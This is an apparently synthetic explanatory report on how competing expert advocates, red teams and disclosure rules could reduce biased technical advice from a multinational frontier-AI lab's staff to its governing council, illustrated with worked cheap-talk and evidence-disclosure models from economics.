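# Competing expert advocates as a remedy for biased technical advice to governments

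## Why might governments get biased advice from an AI lab's own experts?

Competing expert advocacy is a way of advising people who must decide technical questions without being experts themselves. The decision maker hears two or more experts argue for different conclusions, rather than getting a single expert's recommendation. Since the 1980s economists have studied when such a contest reveals what the experts know, and governments have tried several versions of it. The idea has a possible new use in proposed AI laboratories that several governments would run together. Those governments would depend on the laboratory's own staff for technical advice, and the staff may want different decisions than the governments do.

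The best-known of these proposals is called "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version in which countries would share the cost of a very large computing cluster, and a "CERN for Frontier AI" would use it to train frontier models, the most capable of their day. One precedent is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, which the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea fund jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" among its four idealized institutions, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies. In this report, a joint lab is a frontier AI laboratory that several governments fund and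 govern, and its council is the body in which the member governments vote on its main decisions.

Ministers and officials would sit on the joint lab's council, but the lab's staff would train the models, run the tests and keep the results. When the council voted on who may use a new model, nearly everything it knew about the consequences would have come from the staff. A government that doubts what one AI company tells it can at least ask a competitor, but a joint lab might make that harder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that every additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks. That is a reason to have few developers, but fewer developers would mean fewer outsiders who know enough to contradict the staff.

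### Where a bias comes from

Economists call an expert biased when, given the same facts, he prefers a different decision from the one that is best for the person he advises. The size of the bias is the distance between the two decisions. A biased expert need not be dishonest, because two people can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting.

The plainest reason for such a gap is that the experts have a stake in the result. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) mentions investment banks, which advise companies on mergers that the banks stand to gain from, and military advisers, whose political futures may depend on the decisions they recommend. Stock analysts are a better documented case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites earlier studies finding that analysts tend to inflate their recommendations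 of a company's shares when their brokerage firm also underwrites them, even though accuracy improves the analysts' pay and reputation. Staff at a joint lab would have no shares to sell, but releasing a model, unlike shelving it, would vindicate years of their work and help to justify the next budget.

A lab's experts would probably still be somewhat biased even if none of their bonuses or promotions depended on a release, because of who chooses to work there. Someone who thinks that building ever more capable AI is reckless is unlikely to join a frontier lab or stay long. The experts who advise the council will therefore mostly be people who already think such AI should be built, which is one of the questions the council has to decide. Selection can also create the opposite bias, since a joint lab that recruited for caution might end up with staff more reluctant to release anything than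 the governments that pay them. Either way, the bias is hard to spot because experts express it as a judgement of fact. In an autumn 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free teaching site, the lecturer remarks that an adviser who likes military intervention doesn't say so, but says instead that this particular conflict is really serious.

An AI lab's staff can bias advice before anyone gives it, because they control what gets measured. They choose which tests to run on a model, how hard to try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and when to stop looking. Suppose they run two hundred tests of how much a model helps a chemist and four of how much it helps a poisoner. Every number in their report can be correct, and the council will still learn mostly about the benefits. The council can discount the opinions of staff known to favour release, but that won't supply the missing test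 results.

### Claims the council can check and claims it cannot

How much harm bias does depends on whether the council can check what it hears. Economists call advice cheap talk when the expert loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot check it, as with "in our judgement the model is safe enough for general use". Verifiable evidence is evidence that an expert can withhold but that others can check once he shares it, such as a log of test runs that an outside engineer can repeat.

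In theory, it matters a great deal whether an expert's findings can be verified. When the listener knows that the expert holds a verifiable finding, the expert gains little by withholding it, because the listener can infer from the silence that the finding is unfavorable to the expert. The listener can therefore learn everything the expert knows, even when their interests conflict sharply. Under cheap talk, where claims can't be verified, the same conflict can leave the listener with no information.

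Most real advice falls somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable evidence, and Kartik's paper analyzes this middle ground. An expert who exaggerates may face an audit, may have to spend time manipulating his figures, or may simply dislike lying. In Kartik's model, the expert almost always overstates his case anyway, and the listener expects this and discounts the claim. The stronger the deterrents to lying, the closer the expert comes to the truth. A joint lab's test logs would fall towards the verifiable end of this range. But much of what a council would most like to know is how people will misuse a model or how it will behave outside the lab. Advice on those questions is a forecast, and would be close to cheap talk.

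### How widely to release a model

A small example shows how much cheap talk can convey. The council must decide how widely to release a new model, on a scale from 0 (hold it back) to 1 (full release), where higher values mean more users or looser restrictions. The best choice for the council depends on a fact that only the staff know. The fact is numbered to match that choice, so if the fact is 0.4, the council's best choice is 0.4. Before hearing from the staff, the council considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The staff always want 0.1 more than is best for the council, and the council knows this.

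Larger mistakes lead to larger losses. If the fact is f and the council chooses a, the council loses (a − f)² and the staff lose (a − f − 0.1)². With no advice, the council's best choice is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved this problem in general, and their solution is the starting point for most later work on advice from interested experts. They looked for equilibria, that is, for patterns of advice and response from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In every one of them the expert reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the fact lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

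Exact claims fail because the staff face no penalty for exaggerating, so every correction by the council gives them a reason to exaggerate more. Suppose the staff state the fact as a number and the council acts on it. When the fact is 0.4, the staff would like a release of 0.5, so they say 0.5. If the council subtracted 0.1 to correct for this bias, the staff would add 0.2 instead. If the council then subtracted 0.2, the staff would add 0.3, and so on.

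Now suppose the staff can say only "low" or "high", with the cut between the two at 0.5. The council would answer each message with the middle of its range, 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high". If the fact is 0.45, the staff are supposed to say "low". But they want an answer of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so they say "high". They would do the same for any fact above 0.4. If the council realises this and reads "high" as "above 0.4", its answers become 0.2 and 0.7, and the staff now prefer the higher one for any fact above 0.35. If the cut moves to 0.35, they prefer the higher answer for any fact above 0.325. The cut keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps until it settles at 0.3.

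With the cut at 0.3, the council answers "below 0.3" with 0.15 and "above 0.3" with 0.65. When the fact is exactly 0.3, the staff want 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both answers, so they are indifferent. At 0.29 they want 0.39 and prefer 0.15; at 0.31 they want 0.41 and prefer 0.65. They have no reason to misreport on either side of the cut, so the council can believe them. "Above 0.3" is credible because it is so vague. Staff who want slightly more than 0.15 can get it only by sending a message that leads the council to choose 0.65. In the MIT lecture, the same reasoning gives a general formula for the two-message case, with the cut at 1/2 − 2b for a bias of b.

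The staff could not credibly use three messages instead of two. At every cut between ranges, the point the staff want must lie halfway between the council's answers on either side. Because each answer sits in the middle of its range, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy that. Three ranges would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

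With two messages, the council's average squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, against 0.083 with no advice. The typical miss, the square root of this error, falls from about 0.29 to about 0.18. So the advice is worth having, although the typical miss is still larger than the staff's bias.

The staff gain nothing from their bias either. The council chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of the fact. The bias therefore destroys information without changing the average release. The staff's average loss is 0.041. If they could commit to telling the exact truth and the council believed them, they would lose only 0.01, because they would always get 0.1 less than they want. Honest staff at a joint lab would therefore have their own reasons to want outsiders to check their claims.

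Even 0.031 is a best case. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the council ignores the staff and the staff, knowing this, say nothing useful. The example also assumes the council knows things a real one would not, above all the exact size and direction of the bias. If the staff were too cautious by 0.1, the cut would fall at 0.7 instead. The example also assumes the council has a single goal, when the governments on it may well want different things.

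### What a smaller bias buys

Crawford and Sobel showed that, in the most informative equilibrium, advice improves as the two sides' preferences get closer. In Krishna and Morgan's example with a bias of 0.025, each range the expert can report is 0.1 wider than the last, the cuts fall at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the council's error drops to 0.0083. For any bias b, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give the error as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the largest number of ranges that the bias allows. The first term is the error from having only N messages, and the second is the error added by making the ranges unequal.

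| Staff's bias | The most the staff can credibly say | Council's average squared error | Error if the staff decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | which of four ranges, with cuts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | "below 0.1" or "above 0.1" | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | nothing | 0.083 | 0.052 |

The last column shows what happens if the council stops asking for advice and lets the staff decide. The staff would choose 0.1 too much every time (or full release, once the fact passes 0.9), but the council would still do much better than under cheap talk. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that, quite generally, someone who depends on a better-informed agent does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to what he doesn't know.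 Keeping a veto typically makes things worse for him, unless the conflict is extreme. In the release example, handing over control is the better choice until the bias reaches about a third of the scale. Beyond that, the council should ignore the staff and choose 0.5.

Governments would have good reasons to refuse to let the lab's staff decide. They cannot be sure that the bias is 0.1 and not 0.4, and they would have to answer for a release that went wrong. Still, a remedy should be compared with letting the staff decide, as well as with taking advice from one expert. An arrangement that cut the error from 0.031 to 0.02 would have improved the advice but left the council worse off than if it had let the staff decide. The comparison changes when claims can be checked. In Kartik's main example, once experts face a large enough penalty for lying, asking for advice can be better than handing over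 control, however much their interests differ from the government's.

### Opposing briefs, red teams and minority reports

Krishna and Morgan show that a second expert can help if his bias is opposite to the first's, and institutions have several ways of finding one. The most formal is a rule requiring an opposing brief, a written case against the proposal, before the decision. The brief's author is an advocate, someone whose task or reward is to argue for one side, and he must write against the proposal even if he privately agrees with it. The council therefore learns nothing from the existence of a brief and has to judge its contents. The author normally works from documents. Unless the rule also gives him access to the model, or money for his own tests, he can argue only from the measurements that the staff chose to make.

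A red team is a group assigned to find faults in a plan, a system or an assessment. Its members may come from inside or outside the lab, and they need not recommend a different decision. If they can test the model themselves, they may find evidence that the staff never looked for, which makes a red team the most direct remedy for the staff's control over measurement. But a lab that decides which version of a model the team may test, and for how long, keeps much of that control.

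A minority report is a written dissent by members of the body that gave the majority advice, so its writers have usually seen everything the majority saw and probably know the material better than any outsider. Writing one is voluntary and may harm the dissenters' careers, so the council can learn something from its existence alone. But the dissenters were hired through the same process and work for the same employer as everyone else. If there is no minority report, the council cannot tell whether all the staff agreed or some disagreed but thought it wiser to keep quiet.

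## When do two opposed experts reveal more than one?

Like a lab's staff, legislative committees know more than the people who have to decide, and they often want something different. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a legislature would rely on such committees, and why the US House of Representatives even limits its own power to amend their bills. The House makes its own rules by majority vote, yet by the late 1870s it was passing major bills under motions that allowed neither amendment nor debate.

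Under an open rule, legislators may change a committee's bill however they like, while under a closed rule they must either accept the bill as it stands or keep the status quo.

Gilligan and Krehbiel explain the House's behaviour by the effort it takes to become informed. Under an open rule, a committee whose aims differ from the House's expects its colleagues to discount its advice and rewrite its bill, so it has little reason to study the subject and reveals what it does know only vaguely. A closed rule gives the committee more influence, and so more reason to learn. The resulting policies may lean towards the committee, but in their model the House still gains as long as the two sides' aims are not too far apart and learning does not take too much effort. A joint lab's staff would learn a good deal about an AI model by building it, but whether they did the slow work of looking for its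 dangerous abilities might well depend on whether the council acted on what they found.

### Two experts who report at the same time

In a 1989 paper the same two political scientists added a second informed member with the opposite bias. Battaglini and colleagues restate that model on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easy to apply to the release decision. Suppose the staff still want 0.1 more than is best for the council, and a critic who wants 0.1 less also advises it. The staff and the critic both know the fact exactly, and everyone knows both biases. Each reports without seeing what the other said. If the reports agree, the council believes them. If they disagree, it ignores both and chooses 0.5, as it would with no advice.

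Neither expert can now get the council to believe a lie, because a lie produces a disagreement, and the council then chooses 0.5 instead of the true figure. Sometimes an expert prefers that. When the fact is 0.35, the staff want 0.45. The truth would leave them 0.1 short, but 0.5 is only 0.05 too high, so they lie. When the fact is 0.25, they want 0.35, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.5, so they tell the truth. The staff gain from a disagreement only when the fact lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the critic only when it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. For any bias b, one of the experts gains by lying when the fact is within 2b of 0.5. Inside that band, the council learns only that the fact is there, and it chooses 0.5. Outside the band, it learns the truth.

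The council's average squared error is then 16b³/3, or 0.0053 at a bias of 0.1, compared with 0.031 when the staff are its only advisers and 0.009 when it lets the staff decide. But the error grows with the cube of the bias, so doubling the bias multiplies the error by eight. Once the bias passes a sixth of the scale, the council would do better to let the staff decide. At a quarter, the band covers the whole scale and the two experts' advice no longer helps the council.

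The error also depends on the fallback of 0.5. Suppose the council could bind itself to hold a model back whenever the reports disagreed. The staff would never provoke a disagreement, because holding the model back is the outcome they like least. The critic would provoke one only when the fact was below 0.2, where he prefers no release to the right release. The error would fall to 0.0027, all of it from holding back models that deserved a very limited release.

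Such a promise has two problems. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that a decision maker who could commit to a bad response would get the truth much more easily, but that once the experts disagree he has no reason to carry out that response. The other problem is the extremist, an expert so biased that he always prefers the most extreme action to the right one. In the release example, that means a bias of at least half the scale. An extremist critic would object to every model, so a council that had promised to stop at any objection would never release anything.

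Under a closed rule, the staff would propose a level of release, the critic would comment, and the council could only accept the proposal or keep the status quo. In the 1989 equilibrium, the staff mostly propose what they want, which is 0.1 too much, and the critic supports them when the status quo would be even worse for him. Where the status quo is close to right, his opposition forces the staff to compromise or lose the vote. Battaglini and colleagues calculate an error of 0.0073 for a bias of 0.1, which is worse than under the open rule. At a bias of 0.2, the error is 0.019 under the closed rule and 0.043 under the open rule. When the experts are that biased, the council loses less by accepting a slanted proposal than by using an open rule, under which the experts withhold information.

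### Two experts who speak in turn

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan instead have the experts speak one after the other, in public, so the second knows what the first has said. They remark that if neither expert knew about the other, the decision maker would surely gain from hearing both. In the release example, the staff would then reveal whether the fact was above or below 0.3, and the critic whether it was above or below 0.7. The two reports together would place the fact in one of three ranges, with an error of 0.0098. But the staff of a joint lab would know that the council had a critic, and would choose their words accordingly.

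If the two experts are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing. For example, two staff members might both want too wide a release, one by 0.025 and the other by about 0.11. If the council consulted only the less biased one, it would learn which of four ranges the fact lies in, with an error of 0.0083. Krishna and Morgan work out an equilibrium in which the council listens to both. It still learns only which of four ranges the fact lies in, but the boundaries are now at about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.34, and the error is roughly 0.025, three times as large.

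The cause is again the rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias of the expert who marks the cut between them. That difference is 0.1 for the less biased expert and 0.44 for his colleague, so every cut the colleague marks makes the ranges more unequal. The council could ignore the colleague and get back to 0.0083, but it cannot do better than that. Krishna and Morgan find that everyone, including the more biased expert, would agree beforehand that the council should consult only the less biased one.

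When the experts have opposing biases, however, the council can hear the critic first and then the staff. The critic names a figure, and the council acts on it if the staff accept it. If the staff object and ask for more, the council gives them what they ask for, provided it is at least 0.2 (twice the staff's bias) above the critic's figure.

Suppose the fact is 0.4 and the critic says so. The staff would like 0.5, but they can have only 0.4 or anything from 0.6 upwards. Since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, they have no reason to object. Now suppose the critic says 0.35, hoping for a narrower release. The staff can then have 0.35 or anything from 0.55 upwards, and they take 0.55. If he says 0.2, they can have exactly the 0.5 they want. Understating the fact always gets the critic a wider release than telling the truth, so he tells the truth and the staff accept it.

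This works only for facts below 0.8. If the critic truthfully said 0.85, the council would have to respond to an objection by choosing at least 1.05 to deter the staff from objecting, and it will never choose more than 1. The staff would therefore object to the true figure as readily as to a false one. For facts above 0.8, the council learns only that they are in that range, and it chooses 0.9. Its average squared error over all possible facts is about 0.0007, less than a fortieth of the error with the staff as the only advisers.

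The size of the critic's bias does not affect any of this. Even a critic who wants no model released does best by telling the truth, because every lie leads to more release. The last speaker's bias does matter, because the range that stays hidden is twice as long as that bias. Krishna and Morgan accordingly find that a second expert is useless if he is an extremist and speaks last, and that two extremists reveal nothing in either order.

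| Bias of the staff (and of the critic) | Staff advise alone | Staff decide alone | Both report at once; council chooses 0.5 if they disagree | Critic speaks first, staff last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.0053 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.0053 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.018 |

Each row gives the council's average squared error, and the last is the most surprising. With a bias of 0.3, neither expert would reveal anything alone, but when the council hears both in turn, they reveal the exact fact whenever it lies below 0.4.

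For a joint lab, the order in which the experts speak determines which models the council remains unsure about. If the staff speak last, it is unsure only about the safest models, which deserve between 0.8 and full release. If the critic speaks last, it is unsure only about the most dangerous ones, which deserve less than 0.2. A council that worries most about releasing something dangerous would therefore want the critic to give his figure first and the staff to answer him, the reverse of a procedure in which the staff present a finished assessment and a critic comments on it.

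### Giving the first speaker a reply

The range above 0.8 stays hidden because the right release there is already close to full, so the council cannot threaten the staff with one that is too wide. It could threaten them with one that is too narrow, but only if it could tell justified objections from unjustified ones. The 2001 version of *A Model of Expertise* shows that giving the first speaker a right of rebuttal can solve this problem and bring out the whole truth.

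In the release example, it could work like this. The fact is 0.9, and the critic says so. If the staff object and ask for 1, the critic has the last word and may concede or hold out. The council chooses 1 if he concedes and 0.6 if he holds out. The critic would like 0.8, which is equally far from 1 and 0.6, so he loses nothing by holding out. The staff expect him to do so, and since they prefer 0.9 to 0.6, they don't object.

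Suppose instead that the critic had understated the fact and said 0.85. The council always sets the release that follows if the critic holds out so that a truthful critic would be indifferent between conceding and holding out. For a claim of 0.85, that release is 0.5. But this critic knows the fact is 0.9 and wants a release of 0.8, which is closer to 1 than to 0.5. He therefore concedes and gets a release of 1, which is further from what he wants than the 0.9 he would have got by being honest. The council can tell from his choice in the rebuttal whether he was truthful at the start.

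Rebuttal has this effect only when the biases are opposed. If the first speaker also wanted a wide release, he would have no reason to resist colleagues who asked for more.

### What a small mistake does

Two experts who report at the same time can also reveal everything, provided the council responds to disagreement more cleverly than by choosing 0.5. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) finds that a legislature can reach full efficiency this way under an open rule but never under a closed one, which contradicts the 1989 claim that a closed rule brings out more information.

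In the scheme Battaglini and colleagues describe, the council bases its decision on both reports so that it can punish anyone who might have lied. Suppose the staff report 0.45 and the critic 0.40. Either the true value is 0.40 and the staff exaggerated, or it is 0.45 and the critic understated it. The council can punish both possible liars by choosing 0.60. If the true value is 0.40, the staff wanted 0.50, and 0.60 is as far from that as 0.40 is, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. If the true value is 0.45, the critic wanted 0.35 and would have done much better by being honest. As long as neither bias exceeds a quarter of the scale, the council can always find such a figure.

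It is hard to picture ministers choosing a wider release than either expert recommended when the two recommendations differ by 0.05. In equilibrium the council never has to do this, because both experts tell the truth and so never disagree. But this also means the council cannot learn from the experts' behavior how to interpret a disagreement, so the theorist can assign it whatever beliefs produce the result.

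Battaglini tests such equilibria by letting the experts make mistakes. Each expert almost always observes the true fact, but with some tiny probability observes a random one without knowing it. The experts can now disagree by accident, and the council has to interpret their disagreements sensibly. If it hears 0.45 and 0.40, it will settle on something in between. Staff can then gain a little by shading their report slightly upwards, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Battaglini proves that when the decision has one dimension, no equilibrium in which both experts simply report the truth survives these mistakes, however rare they are. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives.

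The turn-taking arrangement is similarly fragile. Suppose the fact is 0.4 and the critic, in good faith, measures it as 0.38. The staff can accept 0.38 or ask for something from 0.58 upwards. They want 0.5, so they take 0.58, and a slip of 0.02 produces an error of 0.18. A slip in the other direction does little damage, because the staff simply accept 0.42. If the critic were slightly too low half the time and nobody changed their behaviour, the council's error would be close to 0.02, which is worse than letting the staff decide. In practice the critic would probably learn to leave a margin and the council would learn to be less generous with objections, but the advice would then no longer be exact. The 0.0007 in the table is the best opposed experts can do, and real measurements of an AI model are off by a good deal more than 0.02.

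### Asking each expert about something different

Most real decisions have more than one dimension. A council might decide both how widely to release a model and how closely to monitor its users. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) shows that with two experts and more than one dimension, full revelation is almost always possible, even when the experts' interests are very far from the decision maker's.

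Suppose the staff want a release 0.1 wider than the council does but agree with it about monitoring. The critic wants 0.1 more monitoring than the council does but agrees with it about width. The council asks the staff only about monitoring and the critic only about width, and ignores anything else they say. The critic's advice settles the width, so the staff can change only the monitoring, where they want what the council wants. They therefore have no reason to lie, and neither does the critic, who can change only the width.

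The method also works when each expert cares about some mixture of the two questions. The council can ask each expert for the quantity that the other would like to distort, so that a lie moves the decision only in a direction that doesn't benefit the liar. This fails if the two biases lie along a single line, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. The ideal second expert is therefore one who disagrees with the council about something else, rather than the direct opponent of the one-dimensional models.

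The two reports never need to confirm each other, so they can't disagree, and the council never has to interpret a disagreement. That is why the equilibrium survives the small mistakes that eliminated the others. It also depends only on the direction of the biases, not their size.

Battaglini uses the 1977 House debate on the Clean Air Act as his example. Supporters of tighter limits on car emissions presented a great deal of evidence on health and the environment and almost none on the economy, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. He argues that the House learned a good deal from the two sides. It is less clear that the debate fits his equilibrium. If the car industry's bias lay in exaggerating job losses, jobs were the one subject on which the House should not have relied on the industry. Under the theory, a decision maker should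 question each expert about the subject he is least eager to discuss, but lobbies do not choose their topics that way.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, found a further limit to Battaglini's method. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education and a right-wing analyst too much on the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. Either analyst can name a sum so large that the two items together exceed the budget. The policymaker then has to decide how to respond to incompatible reports, which is the problem the method was meant to avoid.

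Ambrus and Takahashi show that if the biases are small compared with the range of possible decisions, the decision maker can always respond in a way that deters both analysts from lying. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, she cannot, because whatever she does, one of them would sometimes gain by lying. For example, if a joint lab's staff wanted nearly all of its computing time for more capable models and the critic wanted nearly all of it for safety research, splitting the questions between them would not bring out the whole truth.

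Levy and Razin's objection, in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2007), applies to a council with one expert. Such a council might hope to get honest answers by asking the staff only about monitoring, where they have no bias. But an answer about one dimension often reveals something about another. Suppose the council believes that models which need closer monitoring also deserve a narrower release, point for point. If the staff understate the monitoring a model needs by 0.05, the council will also widen the release by 0.05. This halves the staff's loss, so they no longer answer honestly even on the question where they agree with the council. In their working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin show that when the conflict is very large, a lone expert can convey information only under "knife-edge assumptions", which fail if anything changes even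 slightly.

Battaglini's result for two experts still holds if the critic reports the right width exactly, because the council then has no need to infer it from what the staff say about monitoring. But if the critic has only a rough idea of the right width, a sensible council will let the staff's answer on monitoring influence its choice of width, which gives the staff a reason to slant that answer.

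### Critics and staff from one small field

All these models assume that both experts know the fact exactly, or nearly always do. A critic of a frontier lab would usually know less than its staff, and the two would often disagree in good faith. Hearing both could still help, because averaging two honest but rough estimates is better than relying on one if their errors are independent. But in the clever equilibria, the council treats any disagreement as evidence that somebody lied, so it would punish experts for honest uncertainty.

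Shared mistakes are worse, because the council would not see them. In the one-dimensional models, agreement between opponents counts as proof of the truth. But the people who can judge a frontier AI model come from a small field, and many of them trained in the same places, read the same papers and trust the same tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the staff and the critic will report the same wrong figure, and the council will be more confident than it would have been with one adviser.

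The assumption that the council knows each expert's bias is also doubtful. Suppose the council thinks it has hired a cautious critic, but the critic privately wants a release 0.1 too wide, just as the staff do. He speaks first and names a figure 0.1 above the truth, and the staff gladly accept it. The council ends up with roughly the release the staff would have chosen alone. Its error is about 0.009, fourteen times what it expects, and it doesn't notice because it expects truthful experts to agree.

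A critic's public statements don't reliably show whether his bias opposes the lab's on a given decision. Someone may sharply criticize a lab's safety tests and still agree with its staff that the lab should exist and that its models should be released. His bias then opposes theirs on the quality of the tests but may match theirs on the release. The council needs to know which way he leans on the decision in front of it. Even Battaglini's equilibrium, which doesn't require knowing the size of the biases, requires that everyone know their directions.

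Experts may also collude, which is easy when they have similar biases. Battaglini notes that if both experts want too much and report at the same time, the council can get the truth by acting on the lower of the two figures, since neither expert can raise it alone. But if they agree beforehand to add the same amount, both benefit and neither has any reason to break the agreement.

Opposed experts on a single scale have nothing to trade, because whatever pleases one displeases the other. With two dimensions they could both gain from a deal, but Battaglini shows that it would not hold in his model if losses are quadratic, as they are here. Suppose the critic agrees to overstate the right width by 0.05 in return for the staff overstating the right monitoring by 0.05. The staff would get half the extra width they wanted and put up with a little extra monitoring, and the critic would get the reverse.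 Each side's loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.005. But once the critic has overstated the width, the staff do best by keeping that gain and telling the truth about monitoring. The critic foresees this and does not overstate the width.

That argument covers one decision and two experts who never have to deal with each other again. A council would vote on many models, probably with the same staff and the same few critics each time. A staff member who broke a bargain with a critic would face him again at a later vote, and might one day want a job or a favourable review from him. Such people can keep bargains that strangers could not, and may not even need to discuss them. A council could look for critics outside the field, such as intelligence analysts or epidemiologists, who would have fewer favours to return. But they would also know less about the model and depend more on the evidence the staff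 chose to show them.

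## What changes when advocates must find evidence and can hide it?

The cheap-talk models do not cover test results, which an AI lab's staff could not easily fake but could withhold, or never look for.

### What silence gives away

The release example shows how much a suspicious listener can learn from silence. Suppose that the staff, who still want 0.1 too much, have proof of the fact that they can show or hide but not alter. If the council took silence to mean that nobody knew, it would choose 0.5. The staff would then hide any fact between 0.3 and 0.5, where 0.5 suits them better than the truth. If the council worked this out, it would answer silence with 0.4, the middle of that range. The staff would then hide facts between 0.2 and 0.4, so the council would lower its answer to 0.3, and so on. The process stops only when the council answers silence with 0, at which point the staff do best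 to show whatever they have.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary, because a single party may disclose everything to a listener who reasons as this council does. But the listener must also be well informed about the subject and what the party wants, so the council has to know that a certificate exists, what it covers and which way the staff lean. If the staff were actually too cautious by 0.1, a council that answered silence with 0 would let them hide every fact below 0.2.

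Competition does not generally protect a listener who lacks this knowledge, but sufficiently opposed interests can. Two staff members who both want 0.1 too much will both hide a fact of 0.4 from a council that chooses 0.5 when it hears nothing. If a critic who wants 0.1 too little holds the same certificate, he hides only facts between 0.5 and 0.7, while the staff hide only facts between 0.3 and 0.5, so one of them always has a reason to speak. The council then learns the fact without knowing either bias or drawing any conclusion from silence. This requires the critic to hold the evidence himself, rather than rely on what the staff pass on.

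### When the staff may have nothing to show

The council can infer bad news from staff's silence only if it knows they have evidence, and staff can always say they haven't run the test yet. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study experts who may or may not have evidence and who want only to make the listener as confident as possible of one conclusion.

Suppose the staff want the council to believe that a model is safe, and the council starts out 50% confident. A test result could leave anyone who saw it with any level of confidence from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. If the council thinks there is an 80% chance that the staff have a result, the staff will hide any result that would leave the council less than 31% confident. If the council thinks the chance is only 50%, it will find silence less suspicious, and the staff will hide any result that would leave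 it less than 41% confident. A log of the lab's computing jobs that showed which tests the staff had run would therefore help the council even if the log contained no results.

Penalties for concealment also help. One that the staff dislike as much as losing ten points of the council's confidence would lower the cut-off from 31% to 22%. Disclosure can also be a burden, since somebody has to prepare the material and remove whatever would help a thief or a rival. A burden of the same size would raise the cut-off to 42%.

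A second expert makes the first more open if the penalty for hiding evidence outweighs the effort of disclosing it, and less open if the effort is greater. With neither penalty nor effort, Kartik and colleagues find that each expert discloses exactly what he would have disclosed alone. The other results follow from an earlier theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), which shows that when two people disagree, each expects further evidence to bring the other closer to his own view. Staff who risk a penalty to hide a bad result leave the council more optimistic than they are. They expect a critic's evidence to undo some of that optimism, so they gain less by hiding and disclose more. Staff who keep quiet about a middling result to save effort leave the council more pessimistic than they are. They expect the critic's evidence to correct this without any effort on their part, so they disclose less.

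The effect is clearest if the critic is certain to settle the question. The staff then expect the council's final view to match their own on average, whatever they do. They would therefore disclose everything to avoid even a tiny penalty for hiding evidence, but nothing if disclosure were even slightly burdensome. When the critic is less certain to settle the question and disclosure is burdensome, the council can end up worse informed with two experts than with one, even if their biases are opposed. Strict secrecy rules at a joint lab could do this if they made it laborious for the staff to share results with the council.

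### Why one neutral investigator will not look hard on both sides

So far, this report has assumed that evidence takes no effort to find. In practice, someone has to look for it, and looking for a model's dangers is slow and often turns up nothing. The council might hire one neutral investigator to look for reasons on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why this can be poor value for money. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of the model.

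The council can widen access to a model, restrict it or leave it unchanged. There may be a strong reason to widen access, such as a large unrealised benefit, and there may be a strong reason to restrict it, such as a serious danger. If only one exists, the council should act on it. If neither exists, or both do and cancel out, it should leave access unchanged. The council cannot observe how hard anyone searches for evidence. It can recognise good evidence but could not prove its quality in a contract dispute. Pay therefore has to depend on the decision, which everyone can verify.

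Suppose the benefit and the danger each have a 50% chance of existing, independently of each other. A search for either costs 1 (say, a million dollars) and finds it 80% of the time if it exists. Any one search therefore has a 40% chance of success.

The investigator must decide at the start whether to make one search, both or none. He gets a bonus if the council changes access and nothing if it leaves access alone, because otherwise he could earn the bonus without searching. With one search, he collects the bonus 40% of the time. A second search earns him a bonus when the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens 24% of the time. But when both succeed, which happens 16% of the time, the findings cancel out and he loses the bonus the first search would have earned. The second search therefore raises his chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points. It costs 1, so the bonus must be 12.5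 to justify it. He then collects 6 on average for searches that cost him 2. If each search had a 50% chance of success or better, no bonus would be large enough, since the second search would lose him the bonus at least as often as it earned him one.

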